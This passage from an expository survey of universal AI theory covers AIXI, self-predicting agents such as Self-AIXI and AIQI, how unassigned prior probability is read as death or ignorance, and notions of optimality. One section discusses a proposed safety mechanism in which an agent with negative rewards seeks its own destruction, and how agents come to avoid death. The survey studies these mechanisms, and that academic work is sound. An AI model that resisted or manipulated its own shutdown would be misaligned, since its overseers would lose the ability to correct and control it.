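Leike and Hutter then removed both obstacles. They settled for an *ε-optimal* policy, whose value is always within ε of the best possible, so exact ties no longer matter. An algorithm can keep its current action until another action's estimate is higher by more than a small tolerance. Because the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often. They also changed the definition of value so that a reward counts as soon as the agent receives it, even if the environment later stops producing output. The rewards within a long enough finite horizon then determine the value to any desired accuracy.

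The result is a limit-computable, ε-optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon. An ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory would eventually settle on a nearly optimal action after any history, but it could not always tell when it had settled, because finding an ε-optimal policy is undecidable.

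## Should the agent also predict its own actions or its returns?

AIXI's prior assigns probabilities to percepts and takes the agent's actions as given. In 2009 Hutter asked what would happen if the agent treated its own actions as random too, put a universal prior on the whole history, and then conditioned on the actions. He placed the question 19th in importance among the 28 problems he ranked.

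One reason to want such a prior is that an agent may not carry out its own plans. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms because its planning formula assumes that it will behave properly next time. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that its plans fail there.

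### Actions as evidence

The joint prior is simply M applied to the sequence of alternating actions and percepts. After a history h and an action a, it forecasts the percept e with probability

M(e | h a) = M(h a e) / M(h a).

The ratio is always defined because M gives every finite string a positive probability. M is a weighted sum of hypotheses about the whole history, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's past actions well, whereas in AIXI's mixture only the percepts change the weights.

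Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use the example of a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause the infection. Suppose that 10% of agents have the parasite, and that an infected agent pets a kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. An agent without symptoms has petted a kitten twice and is considering a third time. Its probability of being infected depends on which actions it counts as evidence:

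| Actions that count as evidence | Infected, if it pets again | Infected, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Past actions | 64% | 64% |
| Past actions and the one it is considering | 88% | 31% |

A mixture like AIXI's over the two conditions, infected and healthy, gives the first row. The second row is causal decision theory and the third is evidential decision theory. The joint prior works like the third row, so an agent using it may avoid petting the kitten, even though doing so would not make the agent any healthier.

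Whether an action is good evidence depends on what produced it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and a model of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An agent that doesn't know where the prize is then uses the model to pick a box. If the agent conditions on its own choice, it becomes certain that the box it picked holds the prize, whichever box that is. The correct probability is 1/2, because the agent's choice, unlike the expert's, did not depend on where the prize was.

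AIXI's mixture avoids this error by assuming independence. Suppose each hypothesis pairs one program that produces the actions with another that produces the percepts, and the pair's weight is the product of the two programs' separate weights. The actions' probabilities then cancel out of the percept forecasts, which leaves AIXI's mixture. The joint prior drops the independence assumption, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents this as an advantage when an agent meets others that resemble it.

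### Planning with the joint prior

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) puts the joint prior's forecasts into AIXI's planning formula and calls the result joint AIXI. Each forecast conditions on the actions up to that point but not on later planned actions. Everitt and colleagues also define an agent that conditions on its whole plan. That agent would treat a plan to pet ten kittens as evidence of infection before petting any of them.

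Solomonoff's theorem needs a computable source for the whole sequence, which in joint AIXI includes the actions. But an agent that plans with an incomputable prior may produce an incomputable sequence of actions, even in a very simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their test environment returns each action as the next percept. This is the problem of the copied bits again, with actions as the odd bits and percepts as the even ones. Along some sequence of actions, M's probability for the correct percept therefore does not converge to 1, and the product of these probabilities tends to zero. AIXI's mixture contains the copying environment, so its probability for the same percepts stays above a positive constant. The joint prior's percept forecasts therefore do not dominate AIXI's mixture. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture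 that AIXI's mixture does not dominate those forecasts either.

Normalising the joint prior makes its probability for the actual percept tend to 1 in any deterministic environment that keeps responding forever, whatever the actions are. But normalising does not restore dominance. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's later theorem on copied bits shows that for some sequences of actions the errors have an infinite sum, so the product of its probabilities for the actual percepts still tends to zero. For random environments, even convergence is an open problem. For example, it is not known whether M_norm learns to predict fair coin tosses interleaved with an adversary's bits.

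These failures arise only after actions that joint AIXI may never take. In the copying environment, if the reward is the percept, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. An agent that settles on this policy produces a computable history, which M learns to predict. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments, or found one in which it fails.

### Why a habit hides the alternatives

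Even a joint prior that predicts the agent's history perfectly in the limit may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. It forecasts the result of an action by dividing the joint probability of the action and result by the probability of the action. As the prior gets better at predicting the agent's usual actions, the probability it assigns to every other action shrinks.

Suppose an agent has opened the left of two doors every day. One hypothesis, with 99.9% of the weight, gives the agent a one-in-a-million chance of opening the right door today and predicts a reward if it does. The other, with the remaining 0.1%, gives that action a 50% chance and predicts no reward. Once the agent conditions on opening the right door, the second hypothesis has 99.8% of the weight, because it made that action far more probable. The agent's forecast for the right door therefore comes almost entirely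 from a hypothesis that had 0.1% of the weight before conditioning.

If the agent's forecasts of its whole future are wrong by at most δ, its forecasts after an action of true probability p can be wrong by up to 2δ/p. If δ is 0.001, the bound is only 0.004 for an action the agent takes half the time. For an action it takes once in a thousand steps, the bound is 2, which doesn't constrain the forecasts.

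### Self-AIXI: one step better than expected

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent based on self-prediction. The agent has a mixture ξ over environments, as AIXI does, and a separate mixture ζ over policies, which learns from the agent's own actions. Let Q(h, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a after history h and then acts as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q.

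Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI maximises only over its next action and averages over everything after that. Its behaviour can still improve, because each action it takes becomes data for ζ.

Suppose that a reward requires two correct moves in a row, and that ζ at first gives each correct move a probability of 1/2. The first correct move then has an estimated value of only half the reward, but the agent still makes it if the alternative has a lower value. The second correct move brings the reward immediately, so the agent makes that too. After enough repetitions, ζ predicts both moves, and the first move's estimated value approaches the full reward. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero similarly train a policy to predict the moves that a search recommends. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

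The main theorem compares the two ideal agents. If Self-AIXI acts in any environment μ from its class, then the expected value of

V*_ξ(h) − V_ξ(h)

tends to zero. V_ξ(h) is the value of Self-AIXI's policy after the history h, and V*_ξ(h) is the highest value that any policy could have. Both are calculated under ξ, not under μ, so the theorem shows only that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI by AIXI's own estimate. If AIXI's prior makes it ignore a door that would pay, Self-AIXI may ignore it too.

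One of the theorem's two conditions is that the list of policies in ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. This is circular, because adding a policy to the list changes ζ and so changes what Self-AIXI does. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a list that meets the condition. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives one with the help of reflective oracles, the kind that Kusum used.

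The other condition is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The gap after a history is the difference between the best possible value and the value the agent expects from its own future behaviour. On average, the gap after the worst next action must be at most 1 + α times the gap after the action the agent takes, where 1 + α < 1/γ and γ is the discount factor. The ratio must therefore stay below 1.11 for γ = 0.9 and below 1.0101 for γ = 0.99.

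The proof uses this condition to get from one step to all steps. Once ζ predicts the agent well, the best single change to its behaviour gains at most some small β. The average gap δ then satisfies δ ≤ β + γ(1 + α)δ, which gives

δ ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the gap is at most about 18β. Without the condition, the factor γ(1 + α) could exceed 1 and the inequality would give no bound.

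Wyeth objects that this condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and gives an example in which it can fail. An agent lives on one island but would prefer to live on another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose, for illustration, that staying gives a reward of 0.5 a day. Jumping in gives 0 on the first day, then 1 a day for ever if the agent swims, or 0 if it sinks. If the agent's self-model assigns swimming and sinking equal probability, then with γ = 0.9 it values jumping at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 for staying, so it stays.

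The agent would swim if it were in the water, because swimming has the higher Q, but it never jumps and so never finds this out. The gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it stays and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it jumps. The second gap is 1.25 times the first, above the limit of 1.11. AIXI would jump, since its formula assumes that it will make the best choice later. The same assumption makes it return to the radioactive rooms. Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a high prior probability that the agent will keep following its own decision rule. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

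Kim and Lee removed the second condition by making the agent explore. With a small probability τ, it takes a random action instead of the one with the highest Q. If there are two actions and τ is 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 0.05. A forecast error can then grow by a factor of at most 20 for each action the agent looks ahead, so the forecasts for every short plan become accurate as the errors on the agent's own path shrink. Kim and Lee proved that this version of Self-AIXI eventually comes within ε of the best attainable value in the true environment, where ε depends on τ. Their proof still assumes that the agent's policy is on its own list.

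### AIQI: predicting the return directly

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), has no model of the environment. It predicts its *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards, from the history and the action it is considering. It cuts the return off after H steps and rounds it down to a multiple of a small number, so only finitely many values are possible. A Bayesian mixture over return-predictors gives each value a probability. AIQI takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability τ it acts at random.

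The agent can't compute the return for a given step until it has received H steps of rewards, so it can't learn from its most recent returns. Kim and Lee solve this by using N separate mixtures in rotation, where N is at least H. If H = 3 and N = 5, the mixture in use at step 16 has learned from the returns at steps 1, 6 and 11. The return at step 11 depends on the rewards at steps 11 to 13, which the agent already has.

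By the optimality theorem, for any ε > 0 there are settings that bring AIQI's value within ε of the best attainable value in the limit, with probability one. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, AIQI achieves this if it explores at most once in 1,000 steps, rounds to multiples of 0.001, looks 66 steps ahead and uses 104 mixtures.

The theorem depends on a grain of truth assumption, which requires each mixture to include the true distribution of the agent's returns when AIQI acts in the true environment. This is circular in the same way as Self-AIXI's condition, because AIQI's behaviour depends on the mixtures. Reflective oracles again solve the problem, if machines with the oracle can also simulate the environment.

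Given this assumption, dominance makes the return forecasts converge along the agent's own path, and exploration makes them accurate for other actions too. AIQI then nearly always takes the action with the best return under its own policy. Kim and Lee show that small one-step losses add up to a small total loss, because discounting limits how many steps matter.

The theorem gives no rate, and the proof suggests that any rate obtained from it would be extremely poor. With the settings above and two actions, the proof requires forecasts on the agent's path to be accurate to about 10^(−129), because exploration contributes a factor of 2,000 for each of the 39 steps in the planning horizon. The theorem also compares the agent with the best that is still possible after its actual history. If the islander explores, jumps and then sinks by another random choice, it satisfies the theorem from then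 on, because no policy could earn anything.

| Agent | What the prior covers | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | If normalised, its percept forecasts converge; no guarantee about reward | A deterministic environment that never stops responding |
| Self-AIXI | Environments and policies, separately | Its value under ξ approaches AIXI's, on average | Its own policy is on its list; it is sensible off-policy |
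| Self-AIXI with exploration | Environments and policies, separately | Its value comes within ε of the best attainable | The true environment and its own policy are on its lists |
| AIQI | Returns, given the history and action | Its value comes within ε of the best attainable | Its mixtures include the true distribution of its own returns |

AIQI has a weakness when it learns from someone else's behaviour, because returns depend on the policy as well as the environment. In Kim and Lee's example, the reward is 1 if every move is action 1, 0 if the first move is right but a later one is wrong, and a small positive amount if the first move is wrong. Suppose that amount is 0.2, and AIQI learns from a player who, after starting correctly, finishes correctly only 10% of the time. It learns that a correct start is worth 0.1 and a wrong start 0.2, before discounting, so it prefers the wrong start.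 An agent with a model of the environment could learn from the same games that choosing action 1 every time gives a reward of 1.

With reflective oracles, Hutter's choice between a joint prior and separate ones makes little difference to what the agent can learn. Wyeth shows that the universal joint prior equals the product of the universal priors over environments and policies, up to a constant factor. The product is one of the hypotheses in the joint prior. Conversely, machines with the oracle can compute the joint prior's forecasts, so its percept forecasts are among the environments and its action forecasts are among the policies. This second step fails for ordinary M, whose forecasts are not lower semicomputable. Even with the oracle, the constant factor guarantees agreement only on histories that the agent's own policy produces, so the two priors can still differ about actions it never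 takes.

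## What should an agent do with the probability the prior leaves unassigned?

For a predictor, normalising never changes which symbol is more probable. But an agent compares actions, and the prior can leave more probability unassigned after one action than after another, so the agent's choice can depend on how it treats that probability.

Suppose a robot can take a road or a bridge. The road brings a reward of 0.7 every day from now on, for certain. For the bridge, the robot's model gives probability 0.8 to a reward of 0.8 every day and leaves the other 0.2 unassigned, because some programs in its mixture print no further percepts once the robot steps onto the bridge. If the discount weights sum to 1, the road is worth 0.7 and the bridge is worth

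0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2x = 0.64 + 0.2x,

where x is the value the robot places on the missing part. It should take the bridge if x is above 0.3.

AIXI's value formula adds up rewards only over percepts that arrive, which amounts to setting x to 0. The bridge is then worth 0.64, and the robot takes the road. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the road is worth −0.3 and the bridge 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16, so the robot takes the bridge.

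With a true probability measure, adding a constant c to every reward would add c to the value of every policy and change no decision. Here it adds c to the value of the road but only 0.8c to the value of the bridge. The robot switches to the bridge once c falls below −0.3, when the daily rewards are still positive, at just under 0.4 for the road and just under 0.5 for the bridge. If both routes gave the same reward, the robot would switch exactly where the reward changes sign.

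### A chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In their definition, an agent dies at step t if the environment returns no percept after its action. A policy chooses actions only after histories that end in a percept, so the agent can never act again. The probability of death after history h and action a is

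L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over all percepts e.

A more familiar model of death is a trap where the agent receives the same percept for ever. Martin and colleagues proved that the two models are equivalent if the reward in the trap is zero. They add a death percept to the environment, which occurs with the missing probability L(h, a) and then repeats for ever. Because this percept carries no reward, every policy keeps its old value. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of zero, although death is not part of its definition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* similarly gives the missing probability to a symbol outside the alphabet.

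Two of their theorems concern an agent that knows the true environment. If no reward is negative, death is the worst possible outcome, so the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it as long as some available action has a positive value. If every reward is negative, death is the best possible outcome, so the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, and its designers would not have to specify which behaviour should trigger the shutdown. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a relatively safe way to self-destruct would be difficult. The mechanism also depends on how the agent models its own destruction. If it expects destruction to bring an endless series of blank percepts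 with negative rewards, rather than an end to percepts, it has no reason to seek it.

An agent that faces real danger becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives. Only its death could count as evidence of the danger, and it cannot learn from that. Suppose each crossing of the bridge kills the robot with probability 0.2. The robot starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of this hypothesis over its normalised version, in which the bridge is safe and everything else is the same. Each crossing it survives multiplies the odds by 0.8. After 21 crossings the odds are about 0.91 to 1, so the robot now thinks the bridge is probably safe, even though fewer than 1% of robots would survive that long.

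Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on its own path tends to zero with probability one in any computable environment, however dangerous. If the risk stays at 0.2 per step, no agent lives for ever, so the result holds only because there are no endless histories to check. But the same proof works for histories drawn from the normalised environment, which are the ones an agent that survived by luck would see.

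The result doesn't extend to actions the agent avoids. If one action is safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so its history is equally probable whether or not the fall would kill it. Its belief that the fall is deadly therefore never weakens relative to its belief that the fall is harmless. According to the paper, AIXI learns that it will live for ever, but not necessarily that no action could kill it.

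Rewards earned before death count only under the *recursive value*, the version of AIXI's value that counts each reward as it arrives. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares it with Hutter's original formula in an environment with two actions. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and the environment then continues for ever without further reward. An agent that maximises the original formula chooses the tiny reward, while one that maximises the recursive value chooses the reward of 1.

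### Does the missing probability track danger?

Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. There is reason to doubt that it does because, as with M, programs that stop at step t hold a share of the weight at least on the order of 2^(−K(t)). This lower bound on AIXI's estimated risk depends on how simple the number t is, not on how dangerous the step is.

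Conversely, the agent's real destruction need not leave any probability unassigned. AIXI's model treats the agent as separate from its environment, so if something smashed the robot's computer, the model might predict that the camera image would go dark and stay dark. The agent would still be predicted to receive a percept at every step.

### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter suggest reading the end of a program's output as a failure to predict any further. On this reading, the robot's model is incomplete because it gives probability 0.8 to one outcome of crossing the bridge but doesn't specify how the other 0.2 is spread over the possible futures. Each way of spreading it gives a proper probability measure, and the set of these measures is called a *credal set*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of crossing the bridge can be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84. The road's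 value of 0.7 lies inside this range, so the robot needs another rule to choose between them.

The rule they study is the *Choquet integral*, introduced by the mathematician Gustave Choquet in 1954. Let u be the utility of an infinite history, and let ν(u ≥ b) be the probability that the model guarantees to histories with utility at least b. If the model stops after a finite history x, the probability of stopping there counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if every continuation of x has utility at least b. The integral is

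∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db + ∫_{−∞}^0 (ν(u ≥ b) − 1) db.

For a true probability measure, this is the ordinary expected value.

In the bridge example, with rewards between 0 and 1, the model guarantees probability 0.8 to every utility level b with 0 < b ≤ 0.8, and probability 0 to higher levels. The first integral is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The second is 0 because every possible history has a utility of at least 0.

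After we subtract 1 from every reward, the possible utilities run from −1 to 0. The first integral is now zero, and the second has two parts. Between −1 and −0.2 the guaranteed probability is 0.8, which contributes (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.16. Between −0.2 and 0 the guaranteed probability is zero, which contributes (0 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.2. The bridge is worth −0.36 and the road −0.3, so the robot still takes the road.

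For a bounded utility function, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility under any measure in the credal set. An agent that maximises it assumes the worst about whatever its model leaves unspecified. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the worst case along with the rest, so it changes no decision.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals AIXI's recursive value if the set of possible rewards is finite, contains no negative values and includes zero. Under these conditions, the worst continuation of a history that stops brings zero reward forever, so the history is worth exactly the rewards already collected. An agent that treats the unassigned probability as death therefore behaves the same way as one that assumes the worst.

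The recursive value and the Choquet integral can differ if zero is not a possible reward. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Under the recursive value, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. But if the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst that can follow a gap is a reward of 1 at every step. The Choquet integral for action 2 is then 4/3, so the pessimistic agent chooses action 2, which an agent using the recursive value avoids.

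The worst case therefore depends on which rewards are possible in principle, even those that never occur. If we add −100 to the list of possible rewards, the Choquet value of the bridge falls from 0.64 to 0.64 − 20 = −19.36, although no program in the robot's model predicts such a reward.

### Utility functions other than reward

The Choquet integral makes sense for utility functions that don't depend on a reward signal. For instance, an agent could value the discounted number of new stars its telescope records. The framework also covers Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprising observations.

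Someone who interprets the unassigned probability as the chance of death can also choose a utility for every finite history. Wyeth and Hutter define a general version of AIXI that maximises the expected value of any non-negative, continuous utility function on finite and infinite histories. Not all of these expected values are Choquet integrals, because a designer may consider an early end better than the worst possible continuation.

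The continuity condition used to guarantee an optimal policy limits how an agent can value death. As a finite history gets longer, the difference in value between stopping there and going on must shrink toward zero. A penalty for dying that is the same at any age violates this condition, but a penalty that shrinks in proportion to the remaining discount weight is allowed.

The pessimistic rule also has an advantage in computability. To value death separately, one needs the probability that a history stops exactly at x, which is ν(x) minus the total probability of its one-step extensions. An algorithm can approximate both quantities from below, but its estimates of the difference may move up and down. The Choquet integral does not need this difference. Let g(x) be the lowest utility of any continuation of x. Lengthening a history rules out some continuations, so g can only rise. For a fixed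 policy and a continuous utility function, the integral equals

g(empty history) + Σ (g(x′) − g(x)) · ν(x′),

where the sum runs over all non-empty finite histories x′, and x is x′ without its last step. If the utility function is non-negative and computable, no term is negative and estimates of the total can only rise. For discounted rewards with a minimum of zero, g(x′) − g(x) is just the latest discounted reward.

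Wyeth and Hutter state the result for any continuous, non-negative utility function that is lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate it from below. If the probabilities are also lower semicomputable, then so are the Choquet value of a policy and the highest value any policy can have. But if the rewards are zero or negative, an algorithm can approximate the recursive value from above but typically not from below. Wyeth's post *AIXI with general utility functions* describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and says that a fuller journal version will follow.

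The practical gain is small so far. Calculating an agent's expected utility after a history requires dividing by that history's probability, so the result may not be lower semicomputable. And Leike and Hutter needed only limit-computable values to show that a nearly optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable.

### What each choice commits the agent to

A third option is to normalise the bridge's probabilities by dividing them by 0.8. The bridge is then worth 0.8, so the robot crosses. The table compares the results. The road is worth 0.7 with the original rewards and −0.3 after subtracting 1 from each reward.

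| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Value of the bridge | Choice | Value after subtracting 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise | 0.80 | Bridge | −0.20 | Bridge |
| Death, worth zero | 0.64 | Road | −0.16 | Bridge |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.64 | Road | −0.36 | Road |

A robot that normalises assumes that the missing probability would turn out like the rest. This is sensible if the programs that stop have just run out of predictions, and it fits with M_norm learning to predict copied bits where M can fail to. But if those programs stop because the bridge collapses, the robot ignores the only sign of the collapse in its model. It can still account for a collapse if a program represents it as endless percepts with zero reward.

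An agent can also normalise in more than one way. Suppose that one of two equally weighted hypotheses assigns probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 and leaves 0.4 unassigned, while the other assigns probability 1 to a reward of 0. Normalising the mixture gives the reward of 1 a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, but normalising each hypothesis before mixing gives 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. A reflective oracle can also assign it, and does so consistently for all the programs that use the oracle, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes this assignment as arbitrary.

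If the unassigned probability is read as the chance of death, AIXI's formula gives being dead a value of zero on whatever reward scale the designer used. A designer who accepts this reading would do better to add an explicit death percept and choose its reward. Adding a constant to every reward, including the one for death, then no longer changes the agent's behaviour.

Using the Choquet integral means accepting both that the model is incomplete and that the agent should assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that incompleteness does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead. An agent that used the midpoint of the range from 0.64 to 0.84 would value the bridge at 0.74 and cross it.

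If the true environment is computable and never stops, the probability the mixture gives to ever stopping on the agent's own path tends to zero, so all three treatments eventually give nearly the same estimate of the value of the agent's current policy. For actions the agent never takes, the unassigned probability may not tend to zero. With rewards between 0 and 1, both the death reading and the worst-case rule count that probability as zero reward, which gives the agent a further reason to avoid those actions.

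## In what sense can a universal agent be optimal?

An agent that avoids an action forever may miss the best reward in its environment, and AIXI can do this however it treats the unassigned probability. AIXI is still optimal by definition, because no policy has a higher expected value under its prior ξ. This property, called *Bayes-optimality*, is weak. The agent with two doors also has it, although it never opens the door that might give more reward. Showing that AIXI is a good agent by more than its own estimate requires a standard that does not depend on the prior.

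### Pareto optimality

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. However, Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones.

Every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, meaning that no rival does better in one of them and at least as well in all the others. If a rival does better than a policy π somewhere, the two must choose different actions after some history that is possible under both. Some environment produces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π in this environment. The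 environment is computable even if π is not, because its program contains only one finite history and one action.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter also showed how much AIXI's behaviour can depend on its universal machine. Let π be any computable policy, such as always opening the left door. Let ν be an environment that gives percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. For a small ε, define a new prior

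ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because it contains ξ with a positive weight. While the agent follows π, the two parts make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights at 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays 99% sure that deviating means zero reward for ever. Only ξ can assign reward to a deviation, so deviating is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The value of following π is the same as under ξ. AIXI with this prior therefore follows π after every history where π's value under ξ is above 0.01, and because it never deviates, it never tests whether deviating really means zero reward.

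The same change of prior hardly affects prediction. It divides the weight of every ordinary environment by 200, which adds ½ ln 200, or about 2.6, to the bound on the summed squared errors along the agent's path. The invariance theorem for Solomonoff induction can have no counterpart for AIXI's behaviour.

Requiring short translators between machines would not exclude this prior. The new machine can run ordinary programs with about eight extra bits. An ordinary machine can simulate the new one given a description of π and ε, which is short if π is simple.

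A dogmatic prior cannot always keep AIXI following a policy π. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. A far-sighted AIXI may follow π for ever and earn an average of 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it eventually stops following π, because it learns when π is about to guess wrongly. At those steps it expects almost no reward from π, so it has almost nothing to lose by deviating.

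For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that reads m random bits and flips the agent's action at each step where the bit is 1. The actions that reach the environment are then uniformly random whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected reward and is therefore Bayes-optimal.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. With discounted rewards, the *Legg–Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is

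Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the value of π in environment ν at the start of its life. This sum equals π's value under the mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest score by definition, provided that the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI.

Changing the universal machine can reverse the ranking of policies. For any version of AIXI, there is an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent takes AIXI's first action and a reward of 1 forever if it takes any other. If a universal mixture puts 99.9% of its weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. A dogmatic prior can likewise bring the score of any computable policy, including one that does nothing, within any ε > 0 of the maximum.

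An agent can score highly without any general ability, even on AIXI's own machine. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards after step 459 carry less than 1% of the weight. An agent can therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI by looking up AIXI's action in an enormous table that covers every history of up to 459 steps, then repeating one fixed action.

These results qualify the role that AIXI plays in forecasts about AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", the theory to which AIXI belongs. It calls this endpoint theoretically well understood. AIXI is an upper bound in the sense that no agent can exceed its score on its own machine. But the continuum has a single endpoint only once a machine is chosen, because another machine gives another endpoint, and the best agent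 on one can be close to the worst on the other. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but regard it as a relative theory of intelligence.

### Self-optimisation and the one-way door

A better standard would compare the agent with one that knows the true environment. A policy is *self-optimising* for a class of environments if, in each of them, its value converges to the best possible value along every infinite history, including histories its own choices would never produce.

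Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class. Some important classes meet this condition. In a *Markov decision process*, the next percept depends only on the current percept, called the state, and the action. If the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its effective horizon grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising, so no dogmatic prior can permanently prevent it from performing well.

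The theorem doesn't help with the class of all computable environments, because no policy is self-optimising for it. A variant of the two-door example, in which the right door is one-way, shows why. The left door gives 0.5 every day. An agent that goes through the right door can never return, and gets 1 every day in the good environment and 0 every day in the bad one.

After any number of days at the left door, the agent's history is the same in both environments. Let B be the expected share of the remaining discount weight that falls before the agent goes through the right door. Compared with the best policy, the agent loses 0.5 · B by waiting in the good environment and 0.5 · (1 − B) by going through in the bad one. These losses sum to 0.5 for any policy and any discounting, so they can't both tend to zero.

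### Optimal from wherever it ends up

*Asymptotic optimality* is more lenient. It compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and only on the histories that the agent's own policy produces. An agent that goes through the bad one-way door becomes optimal, since every policy gets 0 from then on.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined strong and weak versions of asymptotic optimality, and later work added a third. The "gap" in the table is the best attainable value in the true environment minus the agent's value.

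| Notion | Requirement in every environment of the class | Large gaps it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap tends to 0 with probability one | Only finitely many |
| Weak | The average gap over the agent's life so far tends to 0 with probability one | Infinitely many, in a vanishing share of steps |
| In mean | The expected gap tends to 0 | Infinitely many, with vanishing probability |

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because it eventually stops exploring in some of them.

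*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates how this can happen with a small Bayesian agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to its happening at step i, and its discount factor is 0.9.

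At step 0, the probability that action 1 already works is 1/4. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 for action 0, so the agent explores. Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every switch up to step 100, and the probability that the switch will ever happen falls to 1/103. A further try is worth at most 1/103 + 102/103 × 0.45, or about 0.455. Taking action 0 provides no new evidence, so this limit never rises and the agent never tries action 1 again. If the switch happens at step 101, the agent gets half the available reward for ever. With these numbers, the agent stops trying action 1 after any failure from step 8 onwards.

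### When no policy can be asymptotically optimal

Forcing the agent to explore, the obvious remedy, also has limits. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for deterministic policies in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

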